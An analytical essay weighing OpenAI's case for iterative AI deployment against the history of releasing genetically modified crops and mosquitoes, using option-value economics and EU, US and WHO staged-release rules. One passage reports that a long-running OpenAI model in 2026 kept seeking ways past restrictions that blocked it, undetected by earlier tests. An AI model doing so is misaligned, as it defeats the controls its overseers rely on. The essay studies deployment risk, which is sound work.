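# Releasing AI models to learn their risks: lessons from genetically modified organisms

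## The argument that only release reveals the risks

Iterative deployment means releasing AI systems in successive versions and using what people learn from each to make the next one safer. Its best-known defender is OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI tests its models before release and doesn't propose to stop, but it claims that past some point, the only way to find out how a system will go wrong is to let people use it.

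The argument that only release reveals a technology's risks arose in genetic engineering before it arose in AI. A genetically modified organism (GMO) is a living thing whose genetic material people have altered in a way that does not occur naturally by mating or recombination. Researchers began moving GMOs from the laboratory to open fields in the mid-1980s, amid a dispute over whether indoor experiments could ever show what would happen there. They released microbes and crops first and insects later, and farmers, ecologists and regulators have now observed the results for four decades. The record for AI is much shorter. The GMO record is useful for AI only to the extent that a released model resembles a released plant in the respects that matter, which depends on how the developer releases the model.

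### What a release consists of

A GM crop begins with a gene for some useful trait. One common gene, from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, codes for a protein that kills certain caterpillars. Laboratory staff attach a promoter, a stretch of DNA that switches the gene on in plant cells. They then use another bacterium, *Agrobacterium*, which also inserts DNA into plants in nature, to carry the package into plant tissue, or they shoot in microscopic metal particles coated with it. Few cells take up the new gene, called the transgene, and it usually lands in a different place in each cell's DNA. So breeders grow whole plants from many of these cells, keep the line that does best and cross it into varieties that farmers already plant. Trials move from the greenhouse to small outdoor plots, where growers plant the crop away from related crops, bag or remove flowers if they must, and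 destroy leftover plants after harvest. If regulators approve, the company sells seed. Selling seed is deliberate release in the full sense, because it puts the GMO into the open environment on purpose, with no measures to confine it. The plants then shed pollen and set seed on thousands of farms, and the company has no way to shut them down.

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. With a hosted model, the file stays on the developer's computers, and people send requests to it through an app or an application programming interface (API), a connection that other companies can build their software on. The developer can monitor the requests, block an account or add a filter. It can also roll back a release, which means restoring an earlier version or withdrawing the model altogether. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy the file, run it on their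 own machines and alter it by further training.

OpenAI (2024) described the consequences in a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that had asked for views on published weights. The company had worked with Microsoft to find and cut off state-backed hackers who were using two of its hosted models. If those weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without any contact with OpenAI. People who hold the weights can also often remove the safeguards, so OpenAI argued that tests of a model meant for publication should include the changes a malicious user might make to it. OpenAI has a commercial interest here because it sells hosted access, though it also credits published weights with real benefits, such as research on how models work inside, and has published some of its own. Its point about control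 holds regardless, because a developer cannot switch off a copy running on someone else's computer.

Seed in a farmer's barn is therefore more like published weights than like a hosted model, but OpenAI argues mostly from its experience with hosted models.

### OpenAI's case for learning from use

OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) states the argument most plainly. The company published it in April, three weeks after releasing GPT-4, which it had first spent more than six months making safer. Even so, OpenAI wrote, "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because research and testing cannot predict all the good uses people will find for a system or all the ways they will abuse it. The company has to learn the rest from real-world use, so it releases new systems gradually, with safeguards, to a widening group of people, and fixes problems as it learns. It repeated the passage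 to the NTIA a year later.

This argument drew on experience. OpenAI opened its API to developers and researchers in June 2020, and about two years later its *Language model safety and misuse* reported that misuse often came "in different forms than we feared most". The company said it could not have gained such insights without deployment. This is first-hand testimony, but it comes from a firm that earns money by deploying its models. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* noted how well learning from use fits OpenAI's commercial strategy. The argument may still be right, but its convenience for OpenAI is a reason to examine it more carefully.

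OpenAI has argued that experience with weaker AI systems helps make stronger ones safe. In early 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* proposed deploying less powerful versions of the technology to avoid having only "one shot to get it right" with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. In March 2025, *How we think about safety and alignment* turned this into a general theory of AI progress by contrasting two pictures. In the first, AGI arrives at a single discontinuous moment, and all anyone can do is practise for that moment and treat present systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant. OpenAI says it took this approach in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator. OpenAI's former policy lead Miles Brundage called that account a rewriting of history (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting'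 its AI safety history*). In the second picture, a "continuous world", AGI is one point along a series of ever more useful systems, and the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the one already in use, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is the fullest recent restatement of the argument. It reports that a model built to work alone for very long periods did things that the company's evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, made new tests out of the failures, added monitoring of whole sessions and then restored limited access. The paper concluded, "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", and took the episode as support for iterative deployment. The episode does support half of the case, because use revealed something the tests had missed. But the users were OpenAI's own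 staff in a limited, monitored trial, so the company could learn without the public taking part. In agricultural terms, the trial was much closer to a fenced plot than to the sale of seed.

OpenAI has never presented the approach as unconditional. In 2023 it said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), ranked iterative deployment among the most important things the company had figured out, but added that it was not meant as the only safety strategy. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal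 requires safeguards before each increase in capability. If the safeguards have to be in place first, developers have less left to learn from release.

### The same claim about bacteria

Two German sociologists, Krohn and Weyer (1994), made nearly the same observation about engineered microbes in *Society as a laboratory*. They wrote that whether releasing genetically manipulated bacteria harms the environment can be "finally determined only by trying it out". The question was already a practical one, because in 1987 a Californian company had sprayed strawberry plants with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage.

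Their reasons apply to more than microbes. Some effects of a thing arise only from its interaction with a complicated environment. Their example is the insecticide DDT, which built up in body fat, soil and groundwater. Nobody studying it indoors could have been certain what to look for or for how long. Another problem is that someone has to list the dangers before anyone can test for them. In 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama started a serious fire with a candle they were using to look for leaks. A major reactor safety study from the year before had not considered candles, or even burning cable insulation, as a possible start of a major accident.

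The sociologists and OpenAI agree up to this point, but they draw different conclusions. Krohn and Weyer argue that scientists won the freedom to make mistakes on the understanding that they could reverse or interrupt what they did in the laboratory, or that its effects outside would be negligible. An experiment outside the laboratory gives up that protection, so society carries the risk of the scientists' errors. Krohn and Weyer see this as a dilemma that calls for a new division of responsibility, not as a licence to go ahead. They are right that it gives no such licence, because "we can only find out by trying" is equally true of things that nobody should try.

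### Five premises

To get from "release teaches" to "release makes us safer", the argument needs more than Krohn and Weyer's observation. Spelled out, it runs on five premises:

1. Tests before release miss harms that matter.
2. Release brings those harms to light.
3. The harms come to light while they are still small.
4. The developer can then correct the release or take it back.
5. What the developer has learned holds for the next version.

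Of the five claims, the one about tests has the best support, with evidence from reactors and pesticides as well as AI. But it applies to current tests, and tests improve. Economists who model such choices distinguish active learning, where information arrives only if people use the technology, from passive learning, where it arrives through time or laboratory work even without release. A harm that today's tests miss may come to light only through use, or it may be found later without release. After its 2026 failure, OpenAI found that improving a model on tests drawn from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. This shows how much a few real failures can teach, and also that developers can test later models in the laboratory for problems that earlier ones revealed only in use.

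Release reveals a harm only if the harm leaves traces and somebody is looking at them. OpenAI could see the state-backed hackers because their requests passed through its computers. Nobody can monitor the use of published weights that way. Crops can't be monitored as fully either, but an ecologist can take samples at the edge of a field.

Most of the disagreement is over whether harms will show while they are still small, a premise OpenAI ties to continuous progress. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, accepts iterative deployment at present levels of capability, with proper precautions, if developers use it in part "to figure out when to stop". But he denies that progress has been smooth, and he expects safety methods to stop working at certain points, just as new capabilities make their failure far more dangerous. He argues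 that when a technology grows exponentially, people who respond only to the effects they can already see will respond too late. Developers will also struggle to tell when to stop if the first clear sign of danger is itself a disaster. OpenAI has applied its reasoning to catastrophic risk as well. In a statement on the subject that a US senator's office put online, the company's Aleksander Madry credited iterative deployment with driving much of its understanding of AI safety. Yet developers can learn little from the misuse of weak systems about a kind of harm that never occurs on a small scale.

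A developer's ability to correct problems after release depends on what it still controls. Mowshowitz separates closed from open iterative deployment for this reason, and thinks a developer can responsibly be much more aggressive with closed deployment because it has better options if something goes wrong. OpenAI says that testing is not enough, and that a developer must also watch a model closely in use, have safeguards that can step in, and be able to suspend the model or undo its release. Most of these measures require the developer to host the model.

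OpenAI itself qualifies the last premise. In 2025 it said the lessons of its older systems were "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and the long-running model of 2026 confirmed this. Earlier models had tended to stop when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept looking for a way past, and the tests that had worked for earlier models did not catch it. Sound lessons can also go unused. Krohn and Weyer describe how the German chemical firm Boehringer discovered that dioxin, a by-product of making certain herbicides, was poisoning its workers. Boehringer changed its process to produce much less dioxin, and in 1957 it told the world's other manufacturers about the danger and the remedy. The American firm Dow filed the letter and forgot it, and output from the uncorrected process grew. AI also has several competing developers, and what one learns from a release protects people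 only if the others learn it too.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. If tests miss some risks and release reveals them, but the harm comes late or nobody can undo it, then release still does damage, even though people learn from it.

### RAND's comparison and three differences

Others have compared the two technologies, but to answer a different question. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compares AI with genetic engineering, nuclear technology, the internet and encryption. For genetic engineering, he draws on the history of research moratoria. In the early 1970s scientists who had learned to join DNA from different organisms feared that a modified microbe might spread and cause cancer, and they voluntarily halted certain experiments. About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference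 in California in 1975 and agreed to resume under restrictions. Four decades later scientists called for a similar halt to the editing of human embryos, but a Chinese researcher still announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018.

Vermeer sees similarities between AI and genetic engineering. Private actors lead both fields but look to national and international bodies for guiding principles, and the researchers themselves often point out the dangers. AI and embryo editing both attract heavy funding, high hopes and international interest. He also sees differences. Setting biological weapons aside as a separate subject, he says that AI has both civilian and military uses and genetic engineering does not. Genetic engineers nearly always handle physical things, such as cell cultures, which strict laws already cover. They also broadly agreed that the risks were real, while AI researchers do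 not. Vermeer concludes that a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed without such agreement, and mentions that many signatories of a 2023 call for one ignored it themselves.

All this concerns whether to stop research. Vermeer does not examine GM crops or any other deliberate release, and his point about physical things seems weaker outdoors, because a seed in a field can multiply and is harder to contain than a flask in a locked cupboard.

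Crop and model releases are most likely to differ in reversibility, self-replication and speed. A developer can withdraw a hosted model in one step, but seed that farmers have planted and saved is hard to recall because many people hold it, and the same is true of published weights. Crops also reproduce, and gene flow, the movement of genes into other populations through pollen, seed or mating, can carry a transgene to places where nobody planted it. A hosted model does not multiply when people use it. Published weights spread only when people copy them, and how reassuring that should be is an open question. Farmers plant most field crops once a year, so a fault has some seasons to show itself before a new variety becomes dominant. A hosted model can reach millions of people within weeks, and its developer may replace it within months, before a slow harm has had time to appear.

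## When learning by release beats waiting

When a step cannot be undone and more information is on its way, waiting for that information has a value of its own. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) derived this result for the development of natural areas in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, but the logic applies to other irreversible decisions.

Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a one-in-four chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 in every period of use. Gains and losses in the second period count 0.9 times as much as those in the first. The technology's average value is zero, since 1 − 0.25 × 4 = 0, so someone who considers only averages will see no difference between releasing it and waiting. Now suppose people will learn whether it is harmful before the second period, whether or not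 they release it. If they have already released it everywhere and can't take it back, they can't act on what they learn. If they have waited, there is a three-in-four chance that they can release it safely and get the benefit, and that chance is worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 today. This is the option value of waiting, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

Environmental economists call this benefit of waiting quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, showed that analysts miss it whenever they replace an uncertain future with its average, and so lean too far towards acting now. A large enough benefit in the first period can still outweigh it. Arrow and Fisher said that irreversibility only reduces the benefits of a step, which people then have to balance against its costs "in the usual way". The OECD traces the idea to their paper and to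 one by Claude Henry from the same year, which named it the "irreversibility effect". According to the OECD, the effect requires an opportunity to learn as well as uncertainty and irreversibility, so delay gains nothing if nobody will know more next year.

### Information that comes only from acting

Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information would arrive by itself. The economist A. M. Freeman pointed out that their conclusion changes if it doesn't, as did Miller and Lad (1984), independently, in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*. When people can learn what a step does only by taking it, they learn nothing by waiting, and the case for taking at least part of the step gets stronger. Fisher and Hanemann accepted this and said it hardly needed algebra. Their terms "dependent" and "independent" learning correspond to learning by release and learning by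 waiting.

They added that its practical importance depends on whether development is the only source of the information and, if so, how much development it takes. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether the seabed off California holds oil worth extracting, but biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without anyone clearing the land. Fisher and Hanemann noted that the oil example concerns the benefits of development, whereas most environmental disputes are about the damage, and they thought separate research was usually the way to find out about damage. In the article's published version, *Quasi-option value* (1987), they called the value of waiting "surprisingly robust" to different assumptions about learning.

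The amount of development matters just as much. Freeman had assumed that any development, however small, would reveal everything. In the example above, a tiny release that revealed everything would be worth almost the full 0.675 even if it couldn't be reversed, because so little would have been released. If only a large release is informative, most of the damage may be done by the time anyone knows. OpenAI's claim that laboratory work can teach only so much addresses the first question, but not how large a release has to be to teach the rest.

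### Gans's model of AI adoption

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, applied the argument to AI in response to calls for a pause. *Economic Policy* published the manuscript in 2025. His model has two periods and a planner, an imagined decision-maker who weighs everyone's gains and losses. The planner chooses how much AI to release in the first period, a share x1 between 0 and 1. Each unit brings a benefit b. With probability μ (mu), the technology is harmful and each unit also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner multiplies second-period gains and losses by a discount factor δ (delta), which is below 1.

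Gans's central assumption is that if the technology is harmful, the chance of noticing the harm in time for the second period equals x1, the share of the population that receives the technology in the first. A release to half the population has a 50 per cent chance of exposing the harm, and a release to everyone is certain to expose it. If no harm is noticed, the planner becomes more confident that the technology is safe. After a release to half the population, for example, the planner's estimate of the risk would fall from 25 per cent to about 14 per cent.

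If the planner can reverse the release, a full release yields b − μd on average in the first period, and it also settles the question. With probability 1 − μ the technology proves harmless and brings b again. With probability μ the planner withdraws it and gets nothing. The total is b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b, which is at least zero whenever

μ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

Without any learning, the planner would release only if μ were no more than b/d. With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, learning raises the highest acceptable risk of harm from 25 per cent to about 39 per cent. Between those two figures the planner expects to lose by the release at first and accepts the loss as the price of finding out. (The 2024 manuscript prints the denominator as d − δb, which must be a slip. That version would permit release at a 50 per cent risk, where the total comes to −0.55.)

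In this model, the planner's best choice is to release fully or not at all, because each extra unit of release provides as much information as the one before. That makes the model awkward to cite in support of releasing AI a little at a time, which is what OpenAI says it does.

Gradualism comes in when the planner can't reverse the release. Whatever share went out in the first period then stays out in the second, harmful or not. The expected value of releasing x1, with the rest to follow if no bad news arrives, works out as

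(b − μd)(x1 + δ) + δμ(d − b) · x1(1 − x1).

The last term is the value of learning. It multiplies x1, the chance of noticing the harm, by 1 − x1, the share the planner is still holding back when the news comes. A bigger release makes bad news likelier to arrive and leaves less to do about it. The best compromise is

x1 = 1/2 + (b − μd) / (2δμ(d − b)),

with a ceiling of 1, and the planner must also compare the result with releasing nothing at all. (The manuscript prints a different numerator here as well.) With the same numbers, the planner should release everything at once only if the risk of harm is below about 15 per cent, against 25 per cent if there were nothing to learn. So the prospect of learning makes an optimistic planner more careful. It also makes a mildly pessimistic one bolder, because at risks between 25 and about 29 per cent a partial release is still better than none. Above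 that the planner should release nothing.

### What each choice is worth

When the risk is exactly 25 per cent, the expected gains and losses of the first period cancel out, so only the learning matters. This makes it easy to compare releasing with waiting while a laboratory looks for harm, which it would find, if it exists, with probability λ (lambda).

| Situation | Best release in the first period | Value |
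|---|---|---|
| The planner can withdraw all of the release | Everyone | 0.675 |
| The planner can withdraw half of it | Everyone | 0.338 |
| The planner can withdraw none of it | Half | 0.169 |
| The planner waits while a laboratory finds harm with probability λ | Nobody | 0.675λ |
| The planner waits and learns nothing | Nobody | 0 |

A release that the planner can withdraw is worth four times as much as one that the planner can't. If the release is irreversible, waiting is better once λ, the laboratory's chance of finding the harm, passes one quarter. If half of the release is recoverable, waiting is better only if the laboratory finds the harm at least half the time. Gans considers only fully reversible and fully irreversible releases, but most real releases of crops and AI models fall somewhere in between, and how much a developer can take back greatly affects whether release is better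 than waiting.

Laboratory testing and release can also run at the same time. If they find harm independently and λ is one quarter, the best irreversible release is to a third of the population. This is worth 0.225, more than either method alone. If the laboratory finds harm at least half the time, it is best to have no irreversible release.

These figures are sensitive to the prior risk. If it is 20 per cent, waiting means giving up an expected gain, and it beats an irreversible release only if the laboratory finds harm at least about 47 per cent of the time. Waiting cannot beat a fully reversible release at that risk, however good the laboratory is. If the prior risk is 30 per cent, release brings an expected loss in the first period, and waiting beats even a fully reversible release if the laboratory finds harm at least about three-quarters of the time. So two people who agree about everything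 in the model except whether the risk is 20 or 30 per cent can reasonably disagree about whether to release.

Gans says that testing before sale works where a product behaves in use much as it did in the test, as with drugs and building materials, but works badly where people change their behaviour in response to the product. Generative AI might make students less motivated by undermining exams, and later give them better ways to learn. A new social media algorithm might look harmless for a few weeks but alter habits over years. In its own summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the journal Economic Policy puts the challenge to advocates of delay this way: "the case for a pause is a case for learning about those harms". A pause in which nobody learns anything is therefore only a delay.

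The examples are fair, but they are all social effects of widespread use. Whether a model will help someone attack a computer network is closer to the question about medicinal plants, since a developer can hire experts to try it without giving the public access. Gans's argument for early release is strong for social harms but fairly weak for harms that experts can test for before release, and a single model can pose both.

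### If learning comes with time

Gans was answering Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), which reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, a new technology can spread across many sectors, and its productivity grows faster than the old one's. It may also cause a disaster that damages every sector using it, and some of those sectors can't switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

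The best policy is then to adopt slowly, starting with the sectors where damage would be smallest, and to speed up later. In an example from the 2023 working paper, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 per cent, any disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back. By Bayes's rule, the probability falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 per cent after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

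Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a technology that promises faster growth should spread more slowly. They assume that damage grows with the technology's power, so faster growth also means a worse disaster. And when the future is going to be very rich, a few years' delay matters little compared with losing that future. The result depends mainly on the first assumption. When they hold the damage constant in the online appendix (2024), faster growth calls for faster adoption instead. They argue that many of the dangers people fear from AI do grow with capability, because better disinformation tools do more harm in the wrong hands. That seems right for misuse, but it is less obvious for other dangers such as mistakes, which a more capable system might make less often.

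The more serious difficulty is that, in this model, a society that uses the technology nowhere for 40 years learns as much about the danger as one that uses it everywhere. Acemoglu and Lensman say they assumed this mostly for simplicity, and defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is fully rolled out. They leave deliberate experiments in a few sectors to future work. So the two models don't really contradict each other about what a planner should do, because they describe different sources of information. Gans's equations also imply caution when the release is irreversible and the risks can be learned in a laboratory.

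### A required trial

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, start from Sam Altman's remark in an interview that the only appropriate way to deal with AI's risks is "to ship product and learn". They agree that use produces information, but ask who should decide how much use to allow. In their model, a developer can try a system out on a limited number of people before releasing it to everyone. The chance of learning something is (n/κ)^α, where n is the number of people in the trial, κ (kappa) is the number that would make learning certain, and α (alpha) is less than 1. Each additional user therefore raises that chance by less than the one before, a diminishing return that Gans's model lacks.

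The best size for a trial then depends on the expected future gain per person from acting on what the trial reveals, divided by the expected net harm from exposing one more person now. Suppose a tenth of the population would be enough for certainty, α is one half and this ratio is 0.1. The formula gives a trial on 2.5 per cent of the population, with an even chance of learning something. If the ratio is 0.2, the trial grows to 10 per cent. Developers tend to use a higher ratio than society would, because they bear little of the harm to others and, by assumption, expect less of it. They therefore run trials that are too large, or skip them.

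Taxes, the usual remedy when a company harms others, don't work well here. If the state charges developers for harm after it happens, optimistic developers expect a small bill and go ahead. If it charges them in advance, the right tax depends on each developer's private beliefs, which developers have a reason to misreport. Guerreiro and colleagues propose limiting the scale of release instead. The regulator either permits full release or requires a limited trial, looks at the results, and then approves the system or has the developer withdraw it. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes to do this. Guerreiro and colleagues mention Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release in April 2026, as an example of such a trial.

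The result depends on judging welfare by the regulator's beliefs and on developers being at least as optimistic as society. If the regulator is the one who misjudges the risks, the limit forces developers to follow that mistaken judgment. Still, the proposal fits the evidence better than a choice between full release and a pause.

Their treatment of irreversible releases is less convincing. They give the second period no weight, so a trial has no value and the regulator should allow whatever looks beneficial on average and forbid the rest. But a small release can provide useful information even if nobody can undo it, because the regulator can still decline to expand it. Gans's model uses the half release this way. Giving the second period no weight suits only a release that can't be kept small, such as an organism that spreads by itself.

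### Real-options studies of GM crops

European economists applied option value to a real decision about genetically modified crops well before anyone applied it to AI. From 1998 the European Union had an unofficial moratorium on approving such crops. In *Biodiversity versus Transgenic Sugar Beet*, Demont, Wesseler and Tollens (2003) asked whether the moratorium had been right for sugar beet engineered to survive weedkiller. The crop could give farmers cheaper and more flexible weed control. Its risks included transgenes spreading to wild relatives, which might be irreversible.

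Their method comes from finance, where an option is the right to buy something later at a fixed price. A government that hasn't yet approved a crop has a similar right, which it uses up by approving the crop. Approval therefore makes sense only if the reversible benefits exceed the net irreversible costs by some multiple greater than one. The economists couldn't put a figure on the irreversible costs, so they calculated how large those costs could be before approval became a mistake. They found that the moratorium was correct if households on average valued the possible irreversible costs at about €1 a year or more. The moratorium meant forgoing about €169 million a year in reversible benefits.

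Whether this kind of calculation favours the moratorium seems to depend on the unit used. One euro is so little that the moratorium looks easy to justify, but that figure spreads the costs over every household in the Union. *Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops* (2005) expresses the limit per hectare of the crop, at between €50 and €212 a year, or 27 to 80 per cent of the reversible benefits. It doubts that the environmental damage from a hectare of beet would be so large, which seems to favour approval. Scatasta, Wesseler and Demont (2006) extended the method to two types of GM maize, one resistant to insects and the other to weedkiller, and estimated that the EU was giving up about €309 million a year on the three crops together.

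Others had already applied real options to pest resistance. Bt maize, which carries a gene from *Bacillus thuringiensis*, loses its value if insects evolve to survive the protein that gene produces, and farmers can't restore the insects' susceptibility at will. Farrow, Morel, Wu and Casman modelled the uncertain net benefits of GM crops in 2001. Building on their work, *The Option Value of Scientific Uncertainty on Pest-Resistance Development of Transgenic Crops* examined how much the answer depends on choosing the right mathematical model of how those benefits change over time. It found that scientific uncertainty matters less than one would expect.

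These studies offer less support for waiting than they seem to. In the sugar beet model, farmers' benefits fluctuate with prices and yields and become clearer over time. The irreversible damage is a fixed number that the planner is assumed to know, so the planner learns nothing about it by waiting. Some of the value of postponement also doesn't come from learning. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* separates the financial kind of option value into the value of new information and a further gain from postponement that would exist even without uncertainty.

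Demont and colleagues also report that most studies of gene transfer in beet suggest field trials can't predict what will happen once farmers have the crop. If so, Europe could not have learned much by waiting if no other country had released GM crops. But farmers in the United States, Argentina and Canada were already planting other GM crops on a large scale, and Europeans could watch them. A country that learns by waiting may therefore depend on another country's release. Gans makes a related point about AI policy. Because what one country learns benefits the others, each will tend to do less of the learning than would be best for all.

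### What the models leave out

In Gans's model, a release is reversible if the damage stops when use stops. Demont and colleagues similarly define irreversible costs as costs that keep arising after the action has ended. By this standard, releasing a hosted model can be partly irreversible even if the developer later switches it off, because someone who used it to steal medical records would still have them.

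The models also barely cover slow harm. Gans assumes that a full release exposes any harm before the next decision. If it does so only one time in five, the value of a fully reversible release drops from 0.675 to 0.135 at the 25 per cent risk used above. A laboratory that catches the harm one time in four then does better.

A model with only two periods may understate the value of information. If a harmless technology kept yielding benefits indefinitely, a planner facing the same benefit, damage and discount factor would accept a full, reversible release at a risk of up to about 77 per cent, rather than 39. But the longer future also makes laboratory results more valuable, and a perfect laboratory would still be the better choice at any risk above 25 per cent.

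Gans is mostly concerned with familiar harms, such as job losses and misinformation, and not with catastrophe. His formula can take a very large damage d, but it then justifies releasing in order to learn only when the risk is very low. With two periods and full reversibility, raising the damage from 4 to 1,000 lowers the acceptable risk to about 0.2 per cent.

All three economic models of AI also follow a single technology, and the planner uses what it learns only to decide how widely people should use that technology. Iterative deployment is supposed to make the next system safer. If the lessons carry over, an early release is worth more than Gans's equations allow, because developers can repair a fault they discover instead of only withdrawing the system. If the next system brings new kinds of danger, the planner has to guess μ again, when people are already using the technology.

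## Releasing in steps

In the economic models, the planner looks at the results once before making the final decision. GMO regulators build in several looks, since a crop can be stopped at most of the steps between the laboratory and the farm. AI developers do something similar when they stage a release, widening access to a model in steps that each depend on the results of the last.

### The European step-by-step principle

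The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) begins with numbered recitals, which give the reasons for the law. Under recital 24, "the containment of GMOs is reduced and the scale of release increased gradually", but only if an evaluation of the earlier steps' effects on human health and the environment "indicates that the next step can be taken". In the laboratory, researchers can find out what protein a transgene produces and whether it poisons the insects they feed it to. In a greenhouse, they can see how whole plants grow. A confined plot exposes the plants to weather, soil and wild insects while growers still control the pollen and seed. Larger trials show how much the results vary between sites and seasons.

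To plant even a small trial, the developer must apply to a national authority with a risk assessment, a monitoring plan and an emergency plan. The authority normally has 90 days to reply, and the developer can't plant without its written consent. If new information about the risks emerges later, the authority can order the developer to change, suspend or end the trial. Afterwards, the developer must report what the trial showed about risks to health and the environment.

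Recital 25 adds that before a GMO can be sold, it must have gone through satisfactory field testing in ecosystems that its use could affect, so a trial in a dry Spanish field would be poor evidence for a crop meant for wet Irish ones. The developer submits its trial data with the application, and other member states have 60 days to object. Any consent lasts at most ten years, during which the developer must monitor the crop, including for unforeseen effects, and the results are public. To renew the consent, the developer must submit a monitoring report at least nine months before it expires, though it can go on selling the crop while the authorities decide. If new evidence of danger appears after consent is given, a member state can provisionally ban the crop on its own territory.

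This is close to the argument for iterative deployment, with an outside judge added. But the legal scholars von Kries and Winter pointed out gaps in it in *Legal implications of the step-by-step principle* (2011). The recital guides how authorities read the rest of the directive but is not binding by itself, although Austria has made it a binding condition in national law. Authorities also have no power to order a test whose only purpose is to inform the next step. A developer may therefore reach the next step and report that nobody noticed any harm at the last one. Von Kries and Winter accept this as evidence only if the earlier step tested for the harm in question. If nobody counted the bees during a field trial, a lack of reports of dead bees means little. The authority can still refuse consent because tests are missing. Von Kries and Winter think it must refuse if an earlier trial could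 have answered the question, rather than leave it to monitoring after sale.

### American permits and the WHO's phases

In the United States, the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, oversees field trials. It overhauled its rules in 2020, but a federal court struck down the new version in December 2024, and APHIS's *Movement of Certain Genetically Engineered Organisms* (2025) restored the earlier rules. If a plant meets certain conditions, such as not being a weed and having a new gene whose function is known, the developer only has to notify the agency 30 days before planting. Other trials need a permit, which the developer must apply for at least 120 days ahead. Plants in a trial that only requires notice must not persist in the environment or leave offspring that could. Developers have to report any harmful effects within six months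 of the trial's end. If a plant escapes, they must tell APHIS as soon as they discover it and follow up in writing within 24 hours. These rules don't guarantee containment. GM bentgrass from a trial in Oregon, for example, spread well beyond its fields.

The American and European systems differ most at the last step. A developer that wants to sell a crop in the United States petitions APHIS for nonregulated status. APHIS (2026) explained in slides for an industry meeting that it must first find that the plant is unlikely to pose a greater plant pest risk than the unmodified plant. The petition must include the reports from every field trial under the agency's rules, so the earlier steps inform the decision. Once APHIS agrees, those rules no longer apply to the crop, whereas a European consent expires. Elsewhere, von Kries and Winter found no step-by-step principle in Brazilian law, while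 China required three stages of field testing but applied vague standards to them.

The World Health Organization's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) recommends a similar sequence for mosquitoes altered to reduce malaria or dengue. Phase 1 takes place indoors. In Phase 2, researchers move the mosquitoes to large outdoor cages or release them at an isolated site. Phase 3 is a series of open releases, in which researchers can eventually measure whether fewer people fall ill. In Phase 4, a public health programme uses the mosquitoes, and monitoring continues.

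The WHO advises researchers testing genetically modified mosquitoes to set "go" and "no-go" criteria before each stage, so that they can't easily relax them after a disappointing result. It also recommends independent monitoring at every phase, and for trials that measure disease it wants an independent board like those that can recommend stopping a drug trial early. The WHO also takes the harm of inaction seriously, because malaria and insecticides already hurt people. One benchmark it mentions is whether the modified mosquitoes would cause more harm than current practice.

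A step can also be useful without revealing much about the organism. Alliance for Science's *WHO issues new guidelines for GM mosquito R&D* (2021) describes a single, very small release of sterile males in Burkina Faso, which the research group Target Malaria carried out to build local capacity for later trials. Sterile males can't show how a gene spreads through a population, but the staff learned how to run a release. The WHO warns that for mosquitoes with gene drives, which are genetic elements that spread by themselves, researchers may have to replace the separate phases after the laboratory with a sequence of expanding releases.

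### The experiment continues on the farm

European regulators at first expected special controls to end once a crop was on sale. One adviser said that if a crop still needed them at that stage, "then we have really lost it". Levidow and Carr (2007), in *GM crops on trial*, traced how this view changed. Some GM crops survive weedkillers that kill nearly every other plant. Critics feared that farmers who sprayed them would leave fields without the weeds and insects that birds eat. Small plots couldn't settle the matter because the damage depended on how farmers would spray. The British government therefore paid for the Farm-Scale Evaluations, a four-year programme on working farms. Researchers compared the wildlife in the GM and conventional halves of each field.

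For sugar beet and spring oilseed rape, spraying did much more harm on the GM half, which had fewer weed seeds and fewer of the insects important to birds. For maize, the GM half did better. But many farmers had treated the conventional maize with atrazine, a weedkiller about to disappear from the market, so the comparison was already going out of date. These trials ran during Europe's moratorium on new approvals, so Europe was learning from a limited release of its own while it also watched other countries' farmers.

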